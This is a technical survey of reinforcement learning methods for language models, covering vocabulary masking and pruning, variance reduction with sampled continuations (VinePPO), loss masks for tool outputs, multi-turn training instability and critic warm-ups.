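If a policy almost never samples most of its vocabulary, a developer could remove those tokens from its choices. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, did this to save computation. For each sentence to translate or image to caption, a separate network predicted up to 1,000 words that the output might need, out of vocabularies of up to 70,000. The model used only those words in supervised training, in REINFORCE and at test time. On the largest translation dataset, reinforcement learning ran 2.7 times as fast and used less than half the memory, and BLEU scores were about as good as with the full vocabulary.

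The researchers fixed each input's list before training the translation model. When they let the lists change during reinforcement learning, training became unstable. Later methods build the list from a language model's own probabilities, and in most of these methods the list changes as the policy learns.

### A mask that follows the policy

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that the size of the vocabulary was a main cause of unstable training. Their method, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO:

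1. Copy the current policy, and keep the copy fixed for a set number of updates, such as 20.
2. At each step of a response, rank the tokens by the copy's probabilities and keep the smallest group that together holds 90 percent. This rule is called top-p, here with p = 0.9.
3. Set the current policy's probability for every other token to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and sample.
4. Score the finished response, subtract the reference penalty, and update the policy and critic with PPO's clipped objective.
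5. After the set number of updates, replace the copy with the current policy.

The reference penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, which may perform poorly on the task. The copy is recent enough to have learned some of the task, but it lags far enough behind to restrain the policy when the policy starts to exploit errors in the reward.

The tests of NLPO covered seven language tasks, using models of 117 and 220 million parameters. In the most detailed test, GPT-2 had to continue a film review in a positive tone, and a classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-2 scored 0.489. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds.

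| Setting | PPO | NLPO |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 0.611 ± 0.023 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 0.620 ± 0.014 |
| Discount of 0.95, copy refreshed every 20 updates | 0.605 ± 0.023 | 0.637 ± 0.013 |
| No reference penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 0.858 ± 0.029 |

The reference penalty affected the model's behavior far more than the mask did. The mask changed the score by between −0.006 and +0.032. Removing the penalty raised the score by about 0.24, but the model then wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie" whatever the review was about.

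The largest gain in the table also came from the best of several mask settings. NLPO scored 0.594 when the copy was refreshed after every update and 0.603 when it was refreshed every 50 updates, both about the same as PPO. It scored below PPO, at 0.579 to 0.588, with masks that kept 50 percent of the probability or less.

Human raters scored the two methods about the same on this task, giving NLPO 3.61 for sentiment and 3.49 for coherence, against 3.58 and 3.46 for PPO. When both followed supervised fine-tuning, NLPO had a small but statistically significant lead in sentiment, 3.73 to 3.64, and no significant lead in coherence.

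Ramamurthy and colleagues report that NLPO beat PPO on all seven tasks by automatic metrics when both followed supervised fine-tuning, and on all five tasks that people rated. Their detailed results are less consistent. For one task, writing a sentence that contains a given set of words, they trained with six different rewards. By CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences, NLPO beat PPO with three of the six rewards after supervised fine-tuning and with only one without it. They attribute the poor results without fine-tuning to the mask, which removes the wrong tokens when it comes from a model that doesn't know the task.

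### A language model used only as a filter

NLPO's mask comes from the policy itself, so it adds little information that the policy doesn't already have. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) introduces TrufLL, which uses PPO to train a small network from random weights. At each step, a separate pretrained language model removes the words to which it assigns too low a probability, and the network chooses among the rest.

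The policy received an image and an answer, such as a picture of a cat and the word "black", and had to write a question with that answer. A separate model then answered the question from the image, and the policy earned a reward if the answer was right. The filtering model did not receive the image, so it could rule out ungrammatical words but not words that didn't fit the picture.

The experiments used CLEVR, which has computer-generated scenes and a vocabulary of 86 words, and VQAv2, which has photographs and a vocabulary of 14,810 words. On CLEVR, the filter that was not trained on the task's own questions left an average of 3.3 words per step. If every step offered exactly that many, there would be about 10^10 possible 20-word questions, compared with 10^39 without the filter.

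The table gives the share of questions that led to the right answer.

| How the policy used prior knowledge of language | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| As a penalty for departing from a language model trained on the task's questions | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| As a filter, from the same language model | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| As a filter, from a model not trained on the task's questions | 0.48 | 0.34 |
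| As a starting point, from supervised training on the questions | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| As a starting point, followed by PPO | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| As a starting point, followed by PPO with a filter | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The same knowledge of language helped greatly as a filter but little or not at all as a penalty. A penalty discourages a bad word only after the policy has sampled it, and a random policy choosing from 14,810 words hardly ever writes a question that earns a reward. With the filter, a random policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the task's questions. Pretraining may therefore help reinforcement learning largely by keeping the policy from producing nonsense.

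A question could get the correct answer without being a good question. On VQAv2, for example, the policy wrote "Which item doesn't turn?" for both a horse and a woman's helmet. Human raters found that the policy with the general filter wrote about as well as the supervised models, but its questions fit the images less well.

The last row is closest to current practice, because the policy already knows the task's language before reinforcement learning begins. In that row, the filter helped when the vocabulary had 86 words and hurt when it had 14,810. On VQAv2, the filtered policy also sampled ten nearly identical questions for an image. The networks were small, so the result may not hold for large models, but it fits the small gains from NLPO. A pretrained policy already avoids most of the words a filter would remove.

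### Rounding errors and rare tokens

In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove rare tokens for a different reason. They argue that the mismatch between training and inference is worst for these tokens.

Their argument starts from the log-probability of a token a, which is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits:

log π(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp( z(b) ), summed over the vocabulary.

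Suppose the generating program's logit for each token b differs from the trainer's by an error ε(b), which is never larger than m in either direction. For small errors, the log-probability of a changes by about

(1 − p(a)) ε(a) − Σ p(b) ε(b), summed over every token b except a,

where p is the trainer's probability. The change is largest when the error on a is +m and every other error is −m. The first term is then m(1 − p(a)). The other probabilities sum to 1 − p(a), so the second part adds the same amount, and

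|change in log π(a)| ≤ 2m(1 − p(a)).

With m = 0.05, the limit is 0.001 for a token with probability 0.99, 0.05 for one with probability 0.5, and 0.099 for one with probability 0.01. The limit is exact only as the errors shrink to zero. At a probability of 0.5, the true worst case is 0.051.

The errors on sampled tokens also don't average out. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.001, and rounding makes the generating program use 0.0015 half the time and 0.0005 the other half. The program samples the token three times as often when its probability is too high, so three quarters of its samples come with an overstated probability. On average, the sampled token's recorded probability is 1.25 times the trainer's.

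Li and colleagues derive the size of this effect for independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ². The most likely overstatement of the log-probability is about

σ² [ (1 − p(a)) (1 − p′(a)) + Σ p(b) p′(b) ], summed over every token b except a,

where p′ is the generating program's probability. This is close to zero for a near-certain token and between σ² and 2σ² for a rare one. With σ = 0.05, each sampled rare token is overstated by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. That sounds negligible, but at the rate Yao and colleagues measured, an 8,000-token response contains about 600 tokens with probabilities of 0.01 or less. Together they would make the response appear roughly 4 to 20 times as likely as the trainer thinks it is.

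### The cutoff and its test

Dynamic vocabulary pruning (DVP) keeps a token only if its logit is within 13 of the highest, which means its probability is at least e⁻¹³, or about 2.3 millionths, of the most likely token's. The generating program and the trainer each make their own list of kept tokens. The generating program samples from its list, and the trainer rescales the probabilities over its list before computing gradients. If the generating program samples a token near the cutoff that the trainer's list lacks, a safety rule discards the whole response.

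The team trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems using RLOO with 16 responses per prompt and up to 16,384 tokens per response. Plain RLOO collapsed early, as the KL divergence between the two programs' policies rose sharply. With DVP, the divergence stayed stable and the model kept learning.

The team also tested two methods that use the ratio of the two programs' probabilities to correct for mismatch. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) weights each token's gradient by this ratio, up to a cap. Masked importance sampling (MIS) drops samples whose weight exceeds a threshold. With TIS, the mismatch persisted and the model learned less well than with DVP. The best run combined MIS with DVP and scored 26.55 percent higher on the 2025 AIME than plain RLOO at its peak.

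That figure compares the best method with a run that collapsed, so it doesn't measure how much pruning improves on MIS alone. The paper gives a threshold of 0.2 for both TIS and MIS but doesn't specify whether it applies to the ratio itself or to the ratio's distance from 1. If it capped the ratio itself, nearly every token would get the same weight and TIS would correct almost nothing, so the second reading would make more sense.

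The theory doesn't explain the choice of cutoff either. The limit 2m(1 − p) hardly changes once a token is rare, going from 0.099 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 at one in a million. The overstatement of sampled tokens also levels off. Nearly all of the 600 rare tokens in the example would pass the cutoff, so pruning would leave most of the accumulated error. The cutoff would make sense if logit errors were much larger for the least likely tokens, but the analysis assumes the same maximum error for every token.

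Pruning also changes the objective, because the policy now maximizes its reward under the mask. Li and colleagues bound the resulting bias by

(largest reward) × (length) × (largest probability removed in any context).

They consider the bias negligible because the list holds effectively all of the probability in nearly every context. But at 16,384 tokens and a reward of 0 or 1, the bound guarantees a bias under 0.01 only if the removed probability stays below 0.0000006 in every context. The bias may well be small, since the average removed probability matters more in practice than this worst case, but the bound alone doesn't show that it is.

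### What a mask costs in exploration

The harm a mask does depends mostly on its cutoff. NLPO's mask leaves the policy only one token wherever the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 or more. This condition held for at least half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B.

A strict mask can remove the second-ranked tokens that reinforcement learning most often promotes, whereas DVP's cutoff removes only tokens that the policy would sample too rarely to learn much from.

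A shorter list can also lead a model to use rare words more often if the list is not based on the policy's current probabilities. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka found that their translation models used the least common words more often than models with the full vocabulary did. Their predictor chose words that suited the whole source sentence, so the list could include an uncommon word and leave out thousands of common but irrelevant ones.

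### Sampling with a mask and training without one

Applying a mask only during sampling creates a mismatch with training. Suppose a top-p mask at 0.9 keeps A, B and C out of five tokens, and every token earns a reward of 1. The policy then has nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. But if the trainer uses the full policy's probabilities and no baseline, the expected gradient for each token's logit is its sampling probability minus its probability under the full policy.

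| Token | Probability in the full policy | Probability when sampling with the mask | Expected push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.556 | +0.056 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.278 | +0.028 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.167 | +0.017 |
| D | 0.07 | 0 | −0.070 |
| E | 0.03 | 0 | −0.030 |

Training lowers the probabilities of D and E, although the policy never sampled them and they are as good as the other tokens. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its full to its masked probability doesn't fix this, because no weight can make up for tokens that are never sampled. The ratio is 0.9 for all three sampled tokens, so it only makes every update a tenth smaller.

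Subtracting the average reward removes these pushes, but the policy still doesn't learn to avoid bad tokens that the mask excludes. Suppose D and E are such tokens and earn 0. The masked policy never samples them, so every sample earns 1, every advantage is zero, and D and E keep their probabilities. If a developer then uses the policy without the mask, it picks D or E one time in ten, and it avoids both over ten such steps only 35 percent of the time.

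Martin and colleagues saw a similar failure when they sampled with the filter but trained the full policy, so that it could later work without the filter. On CLEVR the score dropped only from 0.56 to 0.50, and the policy put 96 percent of its probability on words that the filter allowed. On VQAv2 the score fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and the policy put 8 percent of its probability on allowed words. Adding a penalty for departing from the filtering model raised that share to 71 percent but the score only to 0.12.

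PPO's clipping may have made the VQAv2 result worse. The filter there kept only words with a probability of at least 0.005, which meant at most 200 of the 14,810 words. A random policy would put at most about 1.4 percent of its probability on those words, so the ratio of full to masked probability would start near 0.014, far below the clipping interval. PPO's objective gives no gradient for a bad action whose ratio is already below the interval, so at first the policy could learn only from good actions.

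A pretrained policy starts much closer to its masked version. With NLPO's mask, the ratio for one token is always between 0.9 and 1. The published algorithm samples from the masked policy but computes PPO's ratio from unmasked probabilities, so the ratios start at 1 and the mask doesn't affect clipping. Ramamurthy and colleagues found it critical to use the same sampling method in training and testing, because otherwise training reward was high but test scores were low. DVP avoids the problem by applying the mask in both programs.

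### Removing tokens or limiting their updates

A limit on policy change keeps rare tokens available for sampling. DPPO, for example, lets their probabilities rise much further than PPO's clipping does. DVP doesn't limit how far a token's probability can rise, but it excludes every token below its cutoff. An excluded token gets no samples and no direct gradient, so it can return only if changes to the shared weights raise it back above the cutoff.

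The two approaches also seem to address different failures. The updates that caused the collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiment lowered the probability of tokens that had started out likely, so masking the far tail would not have blocked those updates. Limiting how much probability an update moves, in turn, does little about small errors in the recorded probabilities of rare tokens.

Li and colleagues got their best result by combining pruning with MIS, which suggests that other corrections are still needed after the tail is removed. They compared pruning with TIS and MIS but not with a limit such as DPPO's. A direct test would run pruning and such a limit on the same model with the same mismatch, and vary the cutoff from one in a million to one in a hundred. If training were equally stable at every cutoff, the instability would be coming from the far tail. If training became more stable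 as the cutoff rose, the errors would be coming from rare tokens that DVP currently keeps.

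## What deterministic transitions change

Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same text, so the transitions add no randomness to the reward for a response. The prompt, the model's sampling and the reward itself can still vary, and an exact formula separates their effects.

### Four sources of variance

Suppose a model writes tokens, a tool sometimes returns a result, and one reward R arrives at the end. Write J for the average reward over all prompts, V(s) for the expected reward from state s, Q(s, a) for the expected reward after action a in that state, and s′ for the state that follows. Then

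R − J = [V(prompt) − J] + Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + Σ [V(s′) − Q(s, a)] + [R − V(finished transcript)],

where both sums run over the steps of the episode. Neighboring terms cancel, so the formula holds for every episode.

V(prompt) − J measures how easy the prompt is. Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of an action, so its sum measures how well the policy's random choices turned out. V(s′) − Q(s, a) measures the luck in what the environment did next. The last bracket is noise in the reward, such as a grader that scores the same answer differently on two occasions. Each term averages zero given everything that happened before it. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add:

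variance of R = prompt choice + the policy's own sampling + environment noise + reward noise.

When an action appends a token, the next state s′ is certain and V(s′) equals Q(s, a). The environment noise is then zero, but the other three terms remain.

When a model solves a prompt half the time and an exact checker scores its answers, the reward is 1 or 0 and averages 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from that average, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25, the highest possible for a reward between 0 and 1. The table compares this case with three others. In the last one, the model writes a good search query half the time. A good query finds the necessary page 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent, and the model answers correctly only if it has the page.

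| Case | Prompt choice | Policy's sampling | Environment noise | Reward noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, solved half the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two prompts, solved 90 and 10 percent of the time | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One prompt, with a grader that is wrong 10 percent of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| One prompt, with an unreliable search engine | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |

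Every row has the same total because a reward of 0 or 1 that averages 0.5 always has a variance of 0.25, wherever the randomness comes from. A baseline for each prompt, such as RLOO's, can remove the 0.16 in the second row.

Randomness from the policy's sampling is harder to deal with because the policy also learns from it. Each token's advantage is the signal for updating that token, but it adds noise to the estimates for all the others. Suppose one step of a solution raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55. The reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes about (0.5 / 0.05)² = 100 responses to bring the noise in their average reward down to the size of that effect.

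Deterministic transitions are no reason to stop reducing variance, which also helped on PPO's original robot tasks, where transitions were deterministic. Determinism does simplify the advantage. If no reward arrives between state s and the next state s′, Q(s, a) equals V(s′), so the advantage is exactly V(s′) − V(s).

### Random numbers that the policy can't see

Any environment can be rewritten as a deterministic one, so determinism alone doesn't set text apart. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes the construction, which Ng and Jordan formalized in 2000. All the random numbers that an episode will need are drawn at the start and counted as part of the initial state. Every later transition is then a fixed function of the state, the action and those numbers. For example, a computer dice game is deterministic once the seed of its pseudorandom generator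 counts as part of the state.

Including the random seed in the state doesn't make the game easier, because the player can't see the seed. Suppose a player bets on red or black, and the random number generator's next number will make red win. If the state includes the seed, betting on red is worth 1 and betting on black is worth 0. For the player, both bets are worth 0.5. Jiang points out that an algorithm for deterministic environments would try to match an agent that knows the outcome of every random event in advance.

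Restoring a saved state raises the same problem. If a program restores the simulator's whole memory, including its random number generator, nine continuations that bet on red will all win, and their average reward will be 1 instead of 0.5. Each continuation needs new random numbers for the average to estimate the value the player actually faces.

The policy reads the entire state of a partly written response, so no part of the state is hidden. The transition rule is also known, and continuations from the same text differ only because the model samples the tokens again.

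### VinePPO

The original paper on trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor, included a "vine" variant that estimated values by restarting a simulator from intermediate states. Few environments allowed this. Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, resets them only to their initial state. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, applied the idea to language models, where restarting is easy. Their method replaces the critic's predictions with averages over sampled continuations:

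1. Sample 8 responses to each of 64 prompts from the current policy.
2. Split each response into reasoning steps. For competition problems, the program splits at line breaks and punctuation outside formulas, then tries to divide any step longer than 100 characters at points such as equals signs.
3. At each boundary, give the current policy the prompt and the response so far, and sample K = 9 continuations to the end.
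4. Use the average reward of these continuations as the value of that point.
5. Subtract the value at the start of each step from the value at its end, and assign the difference to every token in the step as its advantage.
6. Update the policy on the original responses with PPO's clipped objective, and discard the continuations.

If 3 of 9 continuations succeed from the start of a step and 7 of 9 succeed from its end, the step's advantage is 7/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.44. If 7 of 9 also succeed after the next step, that step's advantage is 0, regardless of how the response ends. In one of the paper's examples, an eight-step solution to a problem about the vertex of a parabola has two steps that complete the square. Those steps get advantages of 0.2 and 0.5 and the other six get 0, whereas GRPO would give all eight the same advantage.

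The estimates are right on average for any K, but noisy. At a success rate of 0.5, the average of nine rewards has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.24. In another example, two neighboring steps got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a real error or insight. A few unlucky continuations from the boundary between them could lower the first number and raise the second, since both are computed from the average at that boundary.

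VinePPO saves the memory a critic would take, which is 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model during training, but it has to generate much more text. For a response with N steps, it generates K continuations from each of N points, which total about K(N + 1)/2 full responses. With K = 9, that is about 50 extra responses for ten steps and about 450 for a hundred.

### Results and cost

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models pretrained on mathematics, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), after supervised fine-tuning on each task. The tasks were MATH, a set of high school competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses could have up to 1,024 tokens, and every method trained on 64 responses per question. The team tuned PPO extensively, found that λ = 1 worked best,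 and used the same settings for VinePPO without retuning.

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both tasks, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that don't use reinforcement learning. The gap was wider on MATH, the harder task. The table compares the compute used by VinePPO and PPO on MATH.

| | RhoMath, 1.1B | DeepSeekMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
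| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, but those for the smaller one don't quite match. Taking one-ninth as many steps, with each taking 4.75 times as long, would cut the time by a factor of 1.9, not 3, unless VinePPO's early steps ran faster than average.

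The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is less complete. Every method trained on the same number of responses, but that count leaves out VinePPO's continuations. The timing experiment compared VinePPO only with PPO, so it doesn't show how GRPO would have done if it had used the same computation to generate more responses per question.

The best evidence about variance comes from a test in which only K changed. The 1.1-billion-parameter model became more accurate as K rose from 1 to 3 to 9. The estimates are unbiased at every K, so raising K mainly reduced noise. Reducing variance therefore still helped a pretrained policy with deterministic transitions. With larger K, the model also reached a given accuracy sooner, even though each step took longer.

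Kazemnejad and colleagues connect this to the policy's starting point. A random policy needs to improve quickly, so it makes sense to use computation to gather new experience rather than to perfect each update, while a model that is already capable gains more from careful updates. Their results support this for answers of up to 1,024 tokens. For answers of ten thousand tokens, branching at every step would take far more computation.

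### Other uses of intermediate points

Later methods mostly try to get the same benefit from fewer continuations. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) also estimates values by sampling, without a critic, but it does so for segments of a response. Its tree version samples several segments from the same prefix and compares them. The paper argues that sparse rewards of 0 or 1 greatly reduce the variance problem. Such rewards cap the variance at 0.25, but a typical step may change the chance of success by only a few hundredths, so the noise can still be much larger than the effect.

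*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO as a compromise between the vine method and the simplest alternative, which uses the average reward across all prompts as the baseline. GRPO estimates a value for each prompt but not for points within a response. The paper's own method uses GRPO's estimate.

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) returns to using a critic, but uses it less often. It applies the λ discount only at segment boundaries. With λ = 0.95, ordinary PPO gives a reward 1,000 tokens away a weight of practically zero. With 100-token segments, the weight is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6.

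### Text that the model didn't write

When a model calls tools or talks to people, transitions may no longer be deterministic, because part of the next state comes from outside the model. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, also count an environment as nondeterministic if its transitions are too hard to model, as on the open web or a live site with pop-up windows. When several agents act in one environment, the next state depends on all of their actions, so it is uncertain for each agent even if the rules involve no chance.

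Randomness and the ability to restore a state are separate properties, as the table shows.

| What the model interacts with | Does the same action give the same result? | How to return to an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | always | copy the text |
| A calculator | yes | copy the text |
| A computer on which it edits files | usually | copy the text and restore the disk |
| A user simulated by a language model | no | copy the dialogue |
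| A live website or a real person | no | usually impossible |

Tool results also create a practical problem for the trainer. They sit in the same transcript as the model's own tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token it reads. A trainer that treated all of them as actions would raise the probability of a retrieved web page whenever the final answer was right. The usual remedy is a *loss mask*, which *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) defines as 1 for tokens that the model generated and 0 for external tokens. The gradient becomes

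Σ mask × advantage × ∇log π(token | text so far), summed over the whole transcript.

*What Broke & Why* describes a mask that is 1 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 for tool results and retrieved passages. The model still reads the masked text, so it can learn to respond to it.

Experiments support the mask, but its effect varies a lot. *Search-R1* (2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, reports steadier training and better results with the mask on Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. *ZeroSearch* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on seven question-answering datasets. The average score was 36.1 with the mask and 34.5 without it, and the scores were identical on two datasets. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports a much larger effect for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that used both search and Python, whose reward quickly collapsed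 to −1 without the mask. The paper suggests that feedback from several tools may destabilize training more than feedback from one.

Masking removes outside tokens from the gradient, but their randomness still affects the reward. In the search example, the model's chance of success before it writes a query is 0.5, and a good query raises it to 0.8, an advantage of +0.3. Suppose the program measures the value only after the search result arrives. The query then gets +0.5 when the page turns up and −0.5 when it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is correct, but one good query in five gets a penalty. To remove this randomness, the program would have to branch between the query and the result and rerun the search for each continuation.

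### Instability over several turns

Researchers widely report that training is less stable when a model uses tools over several turns. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes PPO and GRPO as stable on single responses but often unstable over several turns, with falling rewards, invalid outputs and exploding gradients. *Turn-PPO* (2025) attributes GRPO's failures partly to noisy advantage estimates, which it argues get noisier in changing or partly hidden environments. In its experiments, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation and dropping the reference penalty did not prevent training from collapsing. Spreading the same number of responses over more questions only delayed it.

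Most of the other explanations don't involve chance in the environment:

- *SimpleTIR* (2025) blames tool output that looks unlike the model's pretraining text. The model responds with improbable tokens, which then become input for the next turn. Training became stable when the researchers discarded transcripts containing a turn with neither complete code nor a final answer.
- *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) finds that training can amplify control tokens too strongly, which breaks the structure of tool calls.
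- *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) observes that the reward often declines before the final collapse, and takes this as a sign of a fault in the optimization rather than bad luck.
- *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) points to too little variance. When every attempt at a question fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the GRPO advantages are zero.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reproduced the decline with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that used tools on math problems. Accuracy first rose, then fell below that of a version without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but fewer calls ran successfully. Incorrect transcripts also contained more tool calls than correct ones. GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole transcript, so a working call in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistakes.

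A short program for a mathematics problem gives nearly always the same output each time it runs, so environment noise in such runs must have been small. These studies are good evidence that training over several turns is less stable, but weak evidence that random tool results cause the instability. A direct test would be to train the same agent twice, once with a fixed stored result for each query and once with results drawn at random.

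### Restoring more than text

To branch after a tool call, a program has to restore any changes the call made. If an agent has installed a software package and the program copies only the conversation to a fresh machine, the transcript will show the installation but the machine won't have the package.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can restart a coding agent from an earlier turn of an attempt. Each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine, and after every turn the system saves the changes to the disk together with the matching conversation. It forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk. For each task, it makes two independent attempts and then three new continuations from a chosen point in each. Unlike VinePPO, which uses continuations only to estimate values, SPROUT trains on them, because its main purpose is to find successes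 on tasks where most attempts fail.

A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SPROUT scored an average of 13.9 points higher on three coding benchmarks than the same model trained with standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5 percent less time. On two of the three benchmarks, GRPO left the model worse than it was before training. Restoring states may not account for the whole gain, because when both initial attempts failed, SPROUT also used feedback from the failed tests to choose where to resume and what to try next.

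Restoring a state is harder when it extends beyond one machine. *Belayer* (2026) explains that repeating the recorded actions isn't safe because many actions have a further effect each time they run. A command that adds a line to a file would add it twice. Belayer avoids part of the problem by preventing agents from changing external systems. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves the browser's memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces, but it can't guarantee that a restored copy will behave identically when external services are involved. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote services, including some that offer no way to save their state. Value estimates need a fresh draw from the same distribution of futures, not an identical future, but a live service may not provide such a draw.

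Conversations add randomness that the developer can't control. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer-service and booking tasks with users simulated by a language model. To imitate incomplete messages, they replaced each sentence of the user's replies with "[inaudible]" with a set probability. When that probability was 40 percent, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with complete replies lost 12.7 points on one benchmark and 10.9 on the other. Training with incomplete replies didn't improve results by more than the variation between runs.

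The team also developed a substitute for restoring states. Two dialogues almost never have the same history, so the agent writes a short note before each action about what the task requires, what is missing and what its last tool calls returned. The method treats turns from different dialogues as the same situation if key parts of their notes match, and it judges each turn against the average outcome of its group. That average serves as V(s), so the method needs no critic or extra continuations. With a 2-billion-parameter model trained on incomplete replies, success on the booking benchmark rose from 72.0 percent with GRPO to 76.8 percent. This 4.8-point gain may be partly due to chance, since Bao and colleagues saw a 6.1-point spread among three runs of a single configuration.

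## Whether a learned critic is still useful

VinePPO gets accurate values for points inside a response by sampling continuations from them, which requires generating a lot of extra text. A critic avoids this by predicting a value at every token in one pass over the response. Its usefulness depends on the accuracy of those predictions, and a pretrained policy creates a problem that PPO's designers did not face.

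### A trained policy and an untrained critic

On the robot tasks, the policy and the critic both started from random weights. The critic's early predictions were wrong, but they could do little harm because the policy was still moving at random, and the two networks improved together. For a language model, developers usually build the critic by copying a language model and replacing its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a new layer that outputs a single number. The copied layers already represent text well, but the new layer is untrained.

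How much a wrong critic hurts depends on λ. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the critic's errors add noise but no bias. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90 percent of the time. If the critic correctly predicts 0.9, a success gets an advantage of +0.1 and a failure −0.9, and the average squared advantage is 0.09. If a new critic predicts 0.2, the advantages are +0.8 and −0.2, and the average square is 0.58, more than six times as large.

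At λ = 0.95, the advantage of a token far from the end comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions over roughly the next 20 tokens. If those predictions are arbitrary, so is the update to an already competent policy.

Initializing the critic as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's developers did, avoids starting with an untrained output layer. Huang and colleagues found that this improved early gradients on short summaries. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VAPO*, a ByteDance study, that it backfires on long chains of reasoning. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores, and its predictions rise as a response gets longer. If they rise by 0.001 per token, then at λ = 0.95 every token far from the end gets an advantage of about 0.02, whether or not the answer is right.

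When a ByteDance team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary PPO, the model's responses became drastically shorter, it answered without reasoning, and it scored only 5 percent on the 2024 AIME.

### Training the critic first

VAPO's main remedy comes from an earlier paper, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). The trainer holds the policy fixed, samples responses from it and fits the critic to the rewards they actually earn. VAPO does this for 50 steps before the policy starts to learn. It also uses separate λ settings for the two networks. The critic learns from targets computed with λ = 1, and the policy uses a λ that depends on the length l of the response:

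λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l).

This gives 0.99 for 2,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The team removed its changes one at a time and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

| Method | Score, percent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO with λ fixed at 0.95 for the policy | 45 |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

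Training the critic first made the largest difference in VAPO. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics, because VAPO also trains the model directly on its own correct answers. Removing that extra loss, which doesn't involve the critic, reduced the lead by 6 points.

Later projects adopted similar warm-ups. *VASPO* (2026) samples eight responses per training prompt from the initial policy and trains the critic on them for two epochs. *T1* (2026), a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, also warms up its critic and gives it a learning rate 15 times the policy's. *T1* chose this rate by tracking explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the critic's learning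 rate was 10 times the policy's and 0.11 when it was 20 times. A value of −39 means that subtracting the critic's predictions from the returns makes their variance 40 times as large.

A critic warm-up has to use the policy's own responses. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point about policies that imitate an expert, because a critic fitted to the expert's returns may be wrong about the imitator's. The same objection applies to *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), which proposes pretraining a value model directly on human preference data, arguing that a reward model trained on a fixed dataset adds no information to it. The value of a half-written response also depends on how the current policy would finish it, which the preference data can't show.

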